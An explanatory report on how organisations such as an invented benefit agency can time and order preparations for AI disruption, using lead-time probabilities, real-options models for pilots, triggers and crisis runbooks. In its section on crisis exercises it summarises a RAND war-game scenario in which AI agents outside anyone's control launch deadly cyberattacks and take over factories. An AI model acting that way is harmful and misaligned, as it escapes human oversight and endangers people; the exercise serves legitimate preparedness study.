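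It helps to calculate the chance separately for each part that would be useful by itself. If the agency could switch on the identity check for new applicants after four months, that part would have a 98% chance of being ready in time, although criminals could still take over existing accounts until the rest was finished.

A measure can also be out of date by the time it is finished. Generative AI was not yet a major concern for most government agencies when Kansas asked for bids, but it had become central to technology planning by the time the project ended.

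### Which estimate to improve first

The start delay is the first thing to consider, because the agency can shorten it without knowing anything more about AI. Deciding a year earlier raises the identity check's chance of being ready in time from 70% to 91%.

Next, the agency should check how long its longest measure will take. Only the ratio of *L* to *P* matters, so doubling the time to get ready has the same effect as halving the lead time. The last column of the table therefore also shows what happens if each measure takes twice as long as expected. The staffing plan still has a 96% chance of being ready in time, so its duration needs little further study, but the claims system's chance drops from 50% to 25%. The agency would probably learn more from calling a few states that have replaced their claims systems than from another month of discussion with its supplier.

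Lead time is the largest source of uncertainty in this case, since *s*² makes up 0.81 of the 1.06 total. But that uncertainty is hard to reduce, and, as with Mosca's inequality, a better forecast helps only if it could change what the agency does.

Other inputs can add more uncertainty to an estimate than the most debated date does. Shaw estimated how much each year's delay in switching to quantum-resistant cryptography would cost four public software systems. The value of the data and the amount of new data each year accounted for 73–91% of the uncertainty, and the arrival date of a quantum computer for 3–17%. Shaw's inputs were assumptions based on public documents, and an early draft overstated the value of two kinds of data about tenfold. An organisation can check figures like these in its own records.

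### Repeating the calculation when forecasts change

Forecasts can move in both directions within a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, and the group's 2026 updates then moved the date earlier. The agency should record its four numbers with their dates and sources, so that it can change one without guessing how it chose the others.

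If a new forecast brings the capability date forward by six months and the adoption lag stays the same, the median lead time falls from 36 months to 30. The chance of being ready in time stays at 99% for the staffing plan, but falls from 91% to 88% for the identity check and from 50% to 43% for the claims system.

The estimates also change when there is no news. After a year without a surge, the median lead time is about 29 months rather than 24, because the earliest possible dates have been ruled out. Estimates of preparation time change too, as work proceeds. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method for construction projects that starts with log-normal durations and revises the forecast during the work. A small agency can do this more simply by replacing the estimate for each finished step with its actual duration and, if the step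 ran late, asking whether the same cause is likely to delay the remaining steps.

With these spreads, a measure has a 90% chance of being ready in time if the median lead time is at least 3.7 times the median time to get it working. To reach that chance, the staffing plan needs a median lead time of about 11 months, the identity check 34 months and the claims system more than 11 years. The agency can compare the lead time in a new forecast with these three figures before recalculating anything.

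## Choosing what to do first and what to postpone

The benefit agency can't start everything at once. To choose what to do first, it has to consider both how likely each measure is to be ready in time and what it would be worth if disruption came early, late or not at all. A measure that will be ready may be poor value if the surge never comes, and it may be worth building one that will probably be late.

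### Robust and timeline-dependent measures

Sarma and colleagues sort measures by how much their value depends on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A robust measure is worth having whether such AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods unlike today's. Their examples for governments include technical experts, the ability to test AI systems and ways of tracking progress. These skills and institutions stay useful when the technology changes.

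A timeline-dependent measure makes sense only under a particular forecast of when disruption will arrive. Strict safety rules that take effect at once, for example, make sense only if it will arrive early. Managers who wait to see what happens to jobs are also relying on a forecast, that disruption will arrive late, although they rarely think of it that way.

For the parking office, tested backups are a robust measure because they help no matter how data is lost. A ten-year lease on a bigger office for more clerks makes sense only if most of the clerks' work is unaffected by AI, and dismissing half the clerks next month makes sense only if AI can replace them almost immediately. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state which date a measure like the lease or the dismissals assumes, so that they can reconsider it when the evidence changes.

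They also match each kind of measure to the evidence that should set it in motion.

| Kind of measure | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security | When someone demonstrates a dangerous capability | Harm can come before wide use |
| Research, skills, computing capacity | Continuously, whatever the forecast | Stopping and starting is costly |
| Help for workers | When effects on jobs, wages or productivity appear | Governments can measure the effects and adjust their response |
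| Systems for paying benefits and retraining people | Before the effects appear | They take years to build |

The last row is an exception to the one above it, because waiting is safe only if the means of responding already exist. If AI automated a broad range of office work quickly, even good retraining programmes might fail, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A state can prepare for this by building the payment system and passing the law for a larger benefit now, then starting payments only when unemployment rises.

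Sarma and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a model that forges identity documents is a security problem for the benefit agency and also changes the work of the staff who check documents. The agency would have to improve its checks at once, but could wait to see how the jobs change.

### The dispute over planning for early dates

People who argue for planning around an early date usually compare the risks of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, organisations that prepared early will have paid for experts and testing facilities sooner than necessary, but these will still have been useful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire.

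Sarma and colleagues counter that money spent on a speculative disruption is not available for present problems. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. Comparing mistakes can also justify almost any precaution, since a planner can always point to a possible catastrophe.

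*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) comes close to accepting that conclusion for governments. It argues that preparing for transformative AI matters so much that a measure can be worth its cost even if there is a 95% chance of wasting the money. This reasoning does not apply well to a single organisation. A measure with a 5% chance of being useful has to save more than twenty times its cost if the disruption comes. A benefit agency that spends $2 million on those odds would need to expect savings of over $40 million in that case.

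Winter and Bullock are much more cautious about rules. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. They therefore want governments to postpone most binding restrictions until the risks are clearer, but to start hiring experts, gathering information and testing AI models now, because this takes years. Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise agencies will never abuse the powers this work gives them.

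A charity can apply the same distinction by training two employees to test AI tools instead of writing forty pages of rules about this year's chatbots, because the training will still be useful when the chatbots have changed.

Organisations can also plan for early dates without giving up slow projects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability warrants, because the world is least prepared for them. He warns against betting everything on them. He estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to real influence, and he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book would therefore have a four in five chance of having influence before transformative AI arrives.

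Acting early makes the most sense for measures that are cheap, slow to build and useful whatever happens. An expensive commitment to one technology has the strongest case for postponement, because a better version may appear soon after the organisation has paid.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models that last problem with real options. A real option is the possibility, without any obligation, of making an investment later, when more is known. The organisation can deploy an AI system fully now, run a pilot or wait. After a pilot or a wait, it sees how good AI has become and deploys only if this is worth the cost. The model covers two periods, here called years, and the benefit in each is

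yearly benefit = *A* × *k* × *m*

*A* is the scale of the work, *k* is the organisation's ability to use AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI available. Clean records and trained staff raise *k*, but the release of a better model does not raise it by itself.

A system installed now captures only a share of later progress, which Tewari calls *ρ*. If AI quality rises from *m* to *M*, the installed system works as if quality were

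*m* + *ρ* × (*M* − *m*)

A system with a high *ρ* is modular, so its owner can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything else.

Suppose the housing association wants a system to handle repair complaints. *A* is £100,000, *k* is 0.8 and *m* is 1, so the system would bring £80,000 of benefit in the first year. The system costs £150,000 and has a *ρ* of 0.2. Using it for a year would raise *k* to 1.0. A pilot costs £30,000, brings no immediate benefit and raises *k* to 1.2. Next year's AI is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5 times as good as today's, an average of 2.5. For simplicity, the example ignores interest.

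- **Deploy now:** the association gains £80,000 this year, pays £150,000 and expects £130,000 next year, because the installed system improves only from 1 to 1.3. The total is £60,000.
- **Wait:** if AI improves to 1.5, a system would bring £120,000, so the association does not buy it. If AI improves to 3.5, it gains £280,000 − £150,000 = £130,000. The average is £65,000.
- **Pilot:** the association gains £30,000 after a small improvement and £270,000 after a large one. The average is £150,000, or £120,000 after paying for the pilot.

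The table repeats the calculation with slow progress, where next year's AI is 1.0 or 1.4 times as good as today's, and with a modular system that captures 80% of any improvement.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Fast progress, modular system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | **£34,000** | £60,000 | **£150,000** |
| Pilot | −£21,000 | **£120,000** | £120,000 |
| Wait | £0 | £65,000 | £65,000 |

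Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but it adds £141,000 to the pilot and only £26,000 to deploying now. A system installed now misses most of the improvement, while an association that has run a pilot can buy the better system and already has staff who know how to use it. Rapid progress can therefore be a reason to experiment more and commit later. Tewari's own illustrative figures show the same reversal. For a system that captures 70% of later progress, deploying now is best if AI is expected to become 1.4 times as good, but a pilot is slightly better if AI is expected to become 2.4 times as good.

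A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than the value it adds to the later decision. If progress is fast, the association's later decision is worth £150,000 on average after a pilot and £65,000 without one, so the association should pay up to £85,000 for the pilot.

Uncertainty also makes waiting more attractive. If the association knew that AI would become exactly 2.5 times as good, waiting would be worth £50,000, which is less than the value of deploying now. Uncertainty raises the value of waiting to £65,000, because the association gains from a large improvement and can decline to buy after a small one.

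These results depend heavily on how much an organisation learns from a pilot. Following Tewari's figures, the example assumes that a pilot adds twice as much to *k* as full use does. He accepts that an organisation may learn more from full use, because staff then have to deal with real cases. If the two increases are swapped, deploying now is worth £86,000 and the pilot £70,000, which reverses the advice.

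The association may learn almost nothing of lasting use from a polished demonstration built around one model. It would learn more from a pilot that showed which complaints need an officer's judgement, how to measure a good decision and where its repair records are wrong, because these findings would still apply if it changed models. It should also decide beforehand which results would lead it to deploy or to stop, or it may pay for one pilot after another.

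The model treats modularity as free, although it can make a system slower and more expensive, and it includes competition only as a simple deduction from the value of delay. Tewari also works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software and can profit when organisations spend money on AI pilots. He may hold investments that the subject affects. However, anyone can check the algebra, which implies that organisations should not run the pilot if progress is slow.

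### What to leave to later AI

If AI keeps improving, an organisation could also leave some of its preparation to later, more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the most ambitious version of this idea. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which they call an intelligence explosion. Some people who expect this think the only problem that needs work in advance is making AI pursue the goals people intend. They reason that if this fails, no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems.

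MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI soon becomes much better at finding new drugs, a laboratory that searches by hand today gains only the drugs it finds before then, and AI will soon find far more. But they give several reasons why other preparations cannot wait.

Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. Criminals may use AI to file false benefit claims well before an agency has AI that it can trust to detect them.

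Some opportunities also disappear with time. Rival countries might agree to share the gains from advanced AI while none of them knows who will develop it first, because a guaranteed fifth of the gains can be worth more to each country than a one in five chance of all of them. Once a country had won, it would have little reason to sign. Two neighbouring councils could similarly agree to share emergency staff before they know which will need help.

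Other work takes time however capable the available AI is, because people need time to learn and institutions have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may help explain why its meeting on the first Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

Early work can also make AI useful sooner. In 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best models available to the public. An agency that settles its security and purchasing rules now can use better models soon after they are released.

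The objection that early work may be wasted is strongest for tasks that AI is quickly getting better at. The housing association would probably regret paying programmers for two years to rewrite software that an AI agent may soon rewrite in weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary. This is true of making a list of retired staff but less true of setting up a new department, and a charity with twelve employees has few hours to spare for either.

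So the organisation has to judge each task separately. The association can wait for a later model to rewrite its old letters in plain English. It should start consulting tenants about automated decisions now, because a better model won't make them trust the association any sooner.

### Funders outside AI

Charitable funders face the same choice between present and future value, and they can change direction more easily than an agency with legal duties. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) addresses funders in areas such as global health and animal welfare. Conrad, the funder of meat alternatives mentioned earlier, gives AGI at least an even chance of arriving within six years.

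He suggests moving money towards obstacles that would remain even if science sped up. AI might solve the technical problems of growing meat from animal cells, but companies would still need permission to sell it, so campaigns to change the law become more valuable relative to laboratory research.

He also wants funders to look outside their usual programmes for projects that might be worth 10 to 100 times as much as an ordinary grant if AI transforms science soon. Suppose a project is worth ten times as much if that happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a 10% chance of it happening, the project is worth the same on average as an ordinary grant, and at 25% it is worth two and a half times as much. A timeline-dependent grant can therefore be better on average than a robust one, even though it will usually fail. But the multiples are guesses, and an enthusiastic funder can easily overestimate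 them.

Conrad's other advice costs less. He says funders should follow AI closely enough to notice a turning point, get to know people who work on it, and use AI agents to do perhaps ten times as much background research on each grant. As an example of poor preparation, he cites the funders of global health and climate work who in 2023 and 2024 gave too little thought to a roughly 50% chance that Donald Trump would return to office. Most of them were then unprepared for cuts to American foreign aid and climate programmes.

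One commenter, Dicentra, found it odd that someone could come to expect AGI so soon without asking whether to leave for a field closer to AI. Conrad agreed people should consider it, and said he had written for those who planned to stay. He thought most grantmakers knew their own field best and that AI funders could hire people with years of experience instead. He admitted that staying might be a form of denial.

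*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought, concludes that people who already know the field and can start at once should focus on the possibility that advanced AI arrives early when trying to prevent an AI takeover. It recommends that funders focus on arrival dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a year or two. By this reasoning, an AI expert working in food policy has a better reason to move to AI work than a food expert who would first need two years of training.

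Those who stay have to choose between quick and slow grants. In one example in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, the best quick grants do five times as much good in their first year as slow ones, and none afterwards. A slow grant that does the same amount of good every year catches up after five years. Suppose AGI would end the slow grant's usefulness and has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within six years, the slow grant stays useful for about nine years on average and does nearly twice as much good as the quick one. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within three years, the slow grant stays useful for just under five, and the quick grant is slightly better. Conrad's forecast is therefore not, by itself, a reason to abandon slow work.

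Some existing projects would also lose less value than one might expect. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* asks charities to test whether their work would survive such a change. One commenter on the post estimated that persuading shrimp producers to stun the animals before slaughter would keep half its value even if the world were certain to end in ten years. Another objected that poverty and malaria cause suffering now. A funder can know that malaria nets bought this year will be useful without an AI forecast.

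### An order for the benefit agency

The invented benefit agency has three measures to put in order.

| Order | Measure | Start now | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency staffing plan | Lists of retired staff, training materials, agreements with other agencies | Hiring, until claims rise |
| 2 | New identity check | The check for new applicants | Features that only a future type of fraud would require |
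| 3 | New claims system | The funding request, legal changes, cleaning up records, a pilot with one simple type of claim | The full contract and the choice of AI model |

The staffing plan comes first because it is cheap and would also help if a recession or a pandemic flooded the agency with claims. Delay would also harm the staffing plan most. If one team has to prepare both measures, doing the staffing plan first lowers the identity check's chance of being ready in time by about 5 percentage points, while the opposite order lowers the staffing plan's chance by about 13.

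The identity check should follow immediately, or start at the same time if the agency has a second team. Fraud is already a problem, so the check will be useful even if AI progress stalls. Criminals already use automated tools, so the agency has no reason to wait for more evidence. Criminals' methods will change, so the agency should choose a check whose parts it can replace.

The claims system is harder to schedule. Benefit systems take years to build, which is a reason to start now, but the full system is expensive, and an AI model chosen today may be outdated long before the work is finished. The agency can resolve most of this conflict by dividing the project. It will need accurate records and legal authority whichever system it buys, so it can start on those now. It can also use the pilot to learn which claims need human judgement before it commits to the full system.

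The organisation should still set a date for deciding on the full contract, because the old system is ageing and delay makes the new one less likely to be ready in time.

Some findings would change this order. If the old system cannot process any more claims, an emergency repair should come first, because new staff would have nothing to do. If most of the recent increase in claims is fraudulent, the identity check should come before the staffing plan, so that staff do not spend time on false applications. If the legislature has to approve the money and will not meet again for a year, the agency should request funding for the claims system this month, before it has finished anything else.

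The agency should sign the full contract sooner if a supplier offers a modular system, a grant is about to expire, or AI progress clearly slows, since each of these reduces what it could gain by waiting. If the pilot shows that AI makes the work much faster but staff need a year to learn to use it, the agency should start training them before choosing the final system.

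## Planning for a sudden crisis

The benefit agency expects to need about nine months for its identity check and three years for its claims system, and a crisis could come before either is ready. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that many people in the AI industry expect a major incident within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies think the incident would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water.

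These are informal opinions, and OpenAI says it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. The companies also have a stake in the subject because they hope to shape the laws that would follow an incident. But the agency cannot have a new claims system by October, whatever it decides today, so it needs a plan for a crisis that happens when it is only partly prepared.

### A "February 2020" moment

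Some people in American AI policy are preparing for a "February 2020" moment, named after the last weeks before the Covid-19 pandemic took over politics. They expect AI to become the country's most important issue almost overnight. They argue that officials will then have no time to develop new ideas, so they will use whatever ideas they already have.

Recent crises give some support to this. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the American government turned earlier reports on intelligence and law enforcement into law. In 2008 Ben Bernanke, head of the central bank, drew on his academic work on the Great Depression, while Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner knew the markets and the people who ran them. In 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert on infectious diseases, relied on three decades of experience and contacts.

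The proposed method is to choose the one to three crises that seem most likely and write a runbook for each, listing who does what, and in what order, once the crisis starts. The tasks should be specific enough to begin at once, and the organisation should revise them twice a year. The organisation then asks what it will wish it had done before the crisis. A policy group may find that its runbook depends on knowing officials and their staff, whom it has never met. The benefit agency may find that its runbook depends on retired staff whose phone numbers it does not have.

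Planners may well guess wrong about which crisis will come, and a ready-made plan can do harm. After 2001 the American government also chose to fight Iraq, partly because of its history with that country. Not every crisis demands an immediate response, and the New Deal began about three and a half years after the 1929 stock market crash. There is also little evidence that runbooks help in an AI crisis. Some people who had planned this way reportedly found it very useful in a smaller incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but this account is second-hand.

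Critics of the idea say the time to act is already here, and one pointed out that OpenAI had paused its training. Supporters say people can push for changes now and still prepare for a larger shock, and that political attention is far below the level that followed Pearl Harbor or Sputnik. The benefit agency can act without settling this debate, because it already has enough fraud to justify starting the identity check, and a runbook takes only a few days to write.

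Managers will tend to wait too long to declare an emergency because their organisation loses credibility if it declares one too early. They can reduce the pressure to wait by agreeing beforehand on what will make them act.

### How to write a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that prompts an organisation to review or start a measure. A usable trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a data source, an owner and an action. "If AI fraud becomes serious, management will consider further steps" does not qualify, because it specifies neither a measurement nor an action.

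The threshold has to leave enough time to respond. If the indicator grows at a steady weekly rate,

threshold = capacity ÷ (1 + weekly growth)^(weeks needed to respond)

Suppose a benefit agency receives 10,000 new claims in a normal week, can process 20,000, and assumes that a surge would grow by 15% a week. If it needs four weeks to bring in retired staff, it has to call them when weekly claims reach 20,000 ÷ 1.15⁴, or about 11,400. That is only 14% above normal, so an ordinary busy week could cause a false alarm. If signed agreements cut the response time to two weeks, the agency can wait until weekly claims reach about 15,100.

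| Indicator | Threshold | Source | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 15,100 in a week | The agency's daily count | Head of claims | Call in retired staff the same day |
| False identities | 10 in a random sample of 200 new claims | Weekly check by hand | Head of fraud | Phone applicants before paying into newly opened accounts |
| Forged documents | A model that anyone can download defeats a check like the agency's | Published tests, read monthly | Head of security | Review the identity check within a week |

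No threshold would help if claims multiplied within days, so the agency needs measures it can switch on immediately, such as a shorter form for simple claims.

The indicators should measure effects, because the cause may be unclear. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. A trigger that requires a "confirmed AI attack" could be met far too late. In autumn 2026, officials confirmed that AI-assisted attacks were rising more than two months after the rise began. The agency can count claims before anyone knows whether a recession, a criminal group or an AI agent caused them.

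### RAND's triggers and its warning

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make governments revise plans based on slow AI progress. One is that AI systems complete several-week software projects by themselves. The other is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

AI has already met the software trigger for some kinds of project. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a collaboration between METR and Epoch AI, reported in April that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. Claude's 11-day rewrite of Bun is another example, although an engineer supervised it. But the trigger does not specify what kind of software counts or how often the AI must succeed. The earlier estimates for a month-long project range from "already here" to January 2028, depending on the kind of work, so two planners could disagree by more than a year about when the trigger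 was met.

AI has probably not met the research trigger, though outsiders cannot be sure. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but that is different from AI's share of the work. A company where AI writes nearly all the code but people choose every experiment could put AI's share above or below half, depending on what it counts. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to agree on a standard way to measure this share, but recognise that each may hesitate to publish figures that could help its competitors or attract regulators.

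Sarma and colleagues also warn against using such indicators to trigger an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations, mastered tests designed to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute what it means when AI crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They therefore prefer to use indicators for continuous assessment.

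Organisations need to review the list of indicators more than once a year. In early 2026 it described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and as limited in carrying out complex operations that matter for national security. AI has since solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and a freely downloadable model has produced working attacks on the Firefox browser. An organisation that reviewed the list only once a year would still be using the old descriptions.

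Others want firmer commitments. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) considers how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Chatham House, the London policy institute that published the paper, proposes that governments agree on "red lines" beforehand. Crossing one, for example by using AI to design biological weapons, would trigger a set procedure, such as reporting the threat.

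Organisations can combine the two approaches according to how serious a mistake would be. Calling in fifty retired staff is cheap and easy to reverse, so the benefit agency can do it automatically when claims reach 15,100. A new test result for AI is harder to interpret, so it should trigger a review with a deadline and a named person who has to report the decision.

### What crisis exercises have found

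RAND runs two-hour exercises in which players respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of runs in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

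Players could not choose a response without knowing who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not do both, so they looked for "no-regret" measures that would help in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. They also had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, did not know which systems they could shut down separately, and wished someone had written a detailed response plan.

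Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had a single official among its twelve players. The exercise is good evidence that informed people felt unprepared, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether the measures they asked for would have worked.

Senior officials ran into some of the same problems in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the government could no longer stop the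 attacks through its influence over the developer.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They did not know how exposed their country's important systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials found broad public warnings less useful than specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk.

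In a US Army exercise, executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command in a 2027 scenario where AI-driven attacks arguably adapted too fast for human defenders to keep up, Breaking Defense reported. One of the Army's senior cyber advisers asked afterwards whether people should be less involved in defence during a conflict than in peacetime. The benefit agency faces a smaller version of this question and should decide now whether its software may block a suspicious claim at night or has to wait for an officer.

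*Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which followed a full-day exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in 2025, recommended that governments start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposals from another RAND exercise.

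Some of what the players lacked, such as backup systems for power and water, is expensive. But any organisation can afford to list its most exposed systems, agree on a threshold for action and decide who may shut something down.

### Emergency teams from outside

An agency without AI experts could borrow them in a crisis. Under one proposal, people outside government would form standby teams that could join an agency at short notice, bringing tested tools and instructions for introducing AI quickly. Such teams could make rushed government adoption of AI less dangerous. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act already allows federal agencies to borrow staff from universities, some non-profits, and state and local governments.

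The main objection is that the agency would still have to approve an outside team's tools, buy them and train its staff during the crisis. Suppose a fraud-detection tool takes six months to build and another five to approve and introduce. If outsiders build it in advance, the agency saves the six months of building, but a three-month surge would still be over before the tool was in use.

The agency can remove much of that wait by preparing a standby team before a crisis. It can sign a contract that takes effect only in an emergency, complete the security checks on team members, and let them practise on its system with invented claims twice a year. A team that has never logged in to the system would be of little use. The team becomes useful if these steps leave only two weeks of preparation to do once the crisis begins.

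Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise noted that most AI talent works in the private sector. The European officials struggled because they depended on the developer for information. If an agency borrows staff from an AI company whose product may be part of the problem, it should therefore have someone independent check their advice.

Some help needs no technical skill. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that employers, charities, unions and community organisations could plan for changes in the workforce and give people credible information. If payments are late, food banks and unions could tell the people affected where to get help, provided they and the agency have agreed beforehand who will supply the information.

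### Plans that exist only on paper

Most weaknesses in a crisis plan are easy to find, because the plan depends on something that nobody has checked. An auditor should ask for evidence that the organisation could produce only if it had used or tested the plan.

| Warning sign | What an auditor would ask to see |
|---|---|
| The plan names departments but no people | Names, deputies and phone numbers, followed by a test call on a Sunday |
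| Managers must "seek approval" during the crisis | A signed document giving someone the authority and a spending limit |
| Nobody measures the trigger | The last four readings and who received them |
| The only copy is on the network that may fail | A printed copy, and a way to reach staff without the agency's email |
| Every exercise was a success | A list of what went wrong, with repair dates |
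| The plan relies on a supplier's promise | The contract, and the result of a test the agency ran itself |
| The text has not changed for a year | The last two revisions and the reasons for them |

The auditor should also test the plan's numbers. Suppose the benefit agency's plan relies on 100 retired staff returning within two weeks, and its list has 100 names. The auditor phones 20 of them, and eight can return. At that rate the agency would get 40 people, and would need 250 names to get 100. With only 20 calls, the true share who can return could easily be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths, so the agency should call the other 80 before relying on either figure.

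An exercise is a better test if staff do not know the scenario in advance and have to carry out the response rather than discuss it. For example, restoring last night's data on a spare computer shows whether the backup works and how long the restoration takes.

### A runbook for the benefit agency

The agency's most likely crisis is a surge of claims whose cause nobody yet knows. The runbook below is an invented outline. It should fit on one page and list names and phone numbers instead of job titles.

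| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 15,100 new claims in a week, or the website down for four hours | Head of claims, or the deputy if there is no answer within 30 minutes | Declare an emergency |
| First hour | Head of IT | Save the system records, disconnect anything that behaves strangely, switch to the backup website if needed |
| First hour, then throughout | Records officer | Write down each decision, who made it, when, on what evidence and what remains uncertain |
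| First day | Head of claims | Call in the first 50 retired staff, keep paying existing claimants |
| First day | Head of fraud | Check a random sample of 200 new claims by hand |
| Second day | Director | If fewer than 10 are false, use the short form for simple claims; otherwise, phone applicants before paying into newly opened accounts |
| By the third day | Head of communications | Tell claimants what has changed, how long they will wait and whom to call; give unions and food banks the same information |
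| Every Monday | Director | Decide whether to call in more staff, and end the emergency after two weeks below 12,000 claims |
| Within a month of the end | Internal auditor | List what failed and who will fix it |

The communication deadline is based on *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, which warns that silence may be impossible by the third day because staff, users and journalists will have started forming their own theories. The agency should still leave out details that would help criminals repeat the fraud.

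Seven officers can complete the first-day check in about a day, since 200 claims at 15 minutes each take 50 hours. The result matters because the agency could easily do more harm than the criminals. If 5% of 15,000 claims are false, stopping every payment would delay 14,250 genuine claimants to catch 750 false claims. The runbook therefore limits the extra check to newly opened accounts. The agency should add a rule that no payment may wait longer than three working days without an officer's review.

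The agency can work backwards from this page to set its tasks for the next few weeks. It has to sign agreements with retired staff, test the short form, and find out whether it can legally delay a payment while it phones the applicant. If it cannot, it should ask the legislature now for that power and for the money for the claims system.
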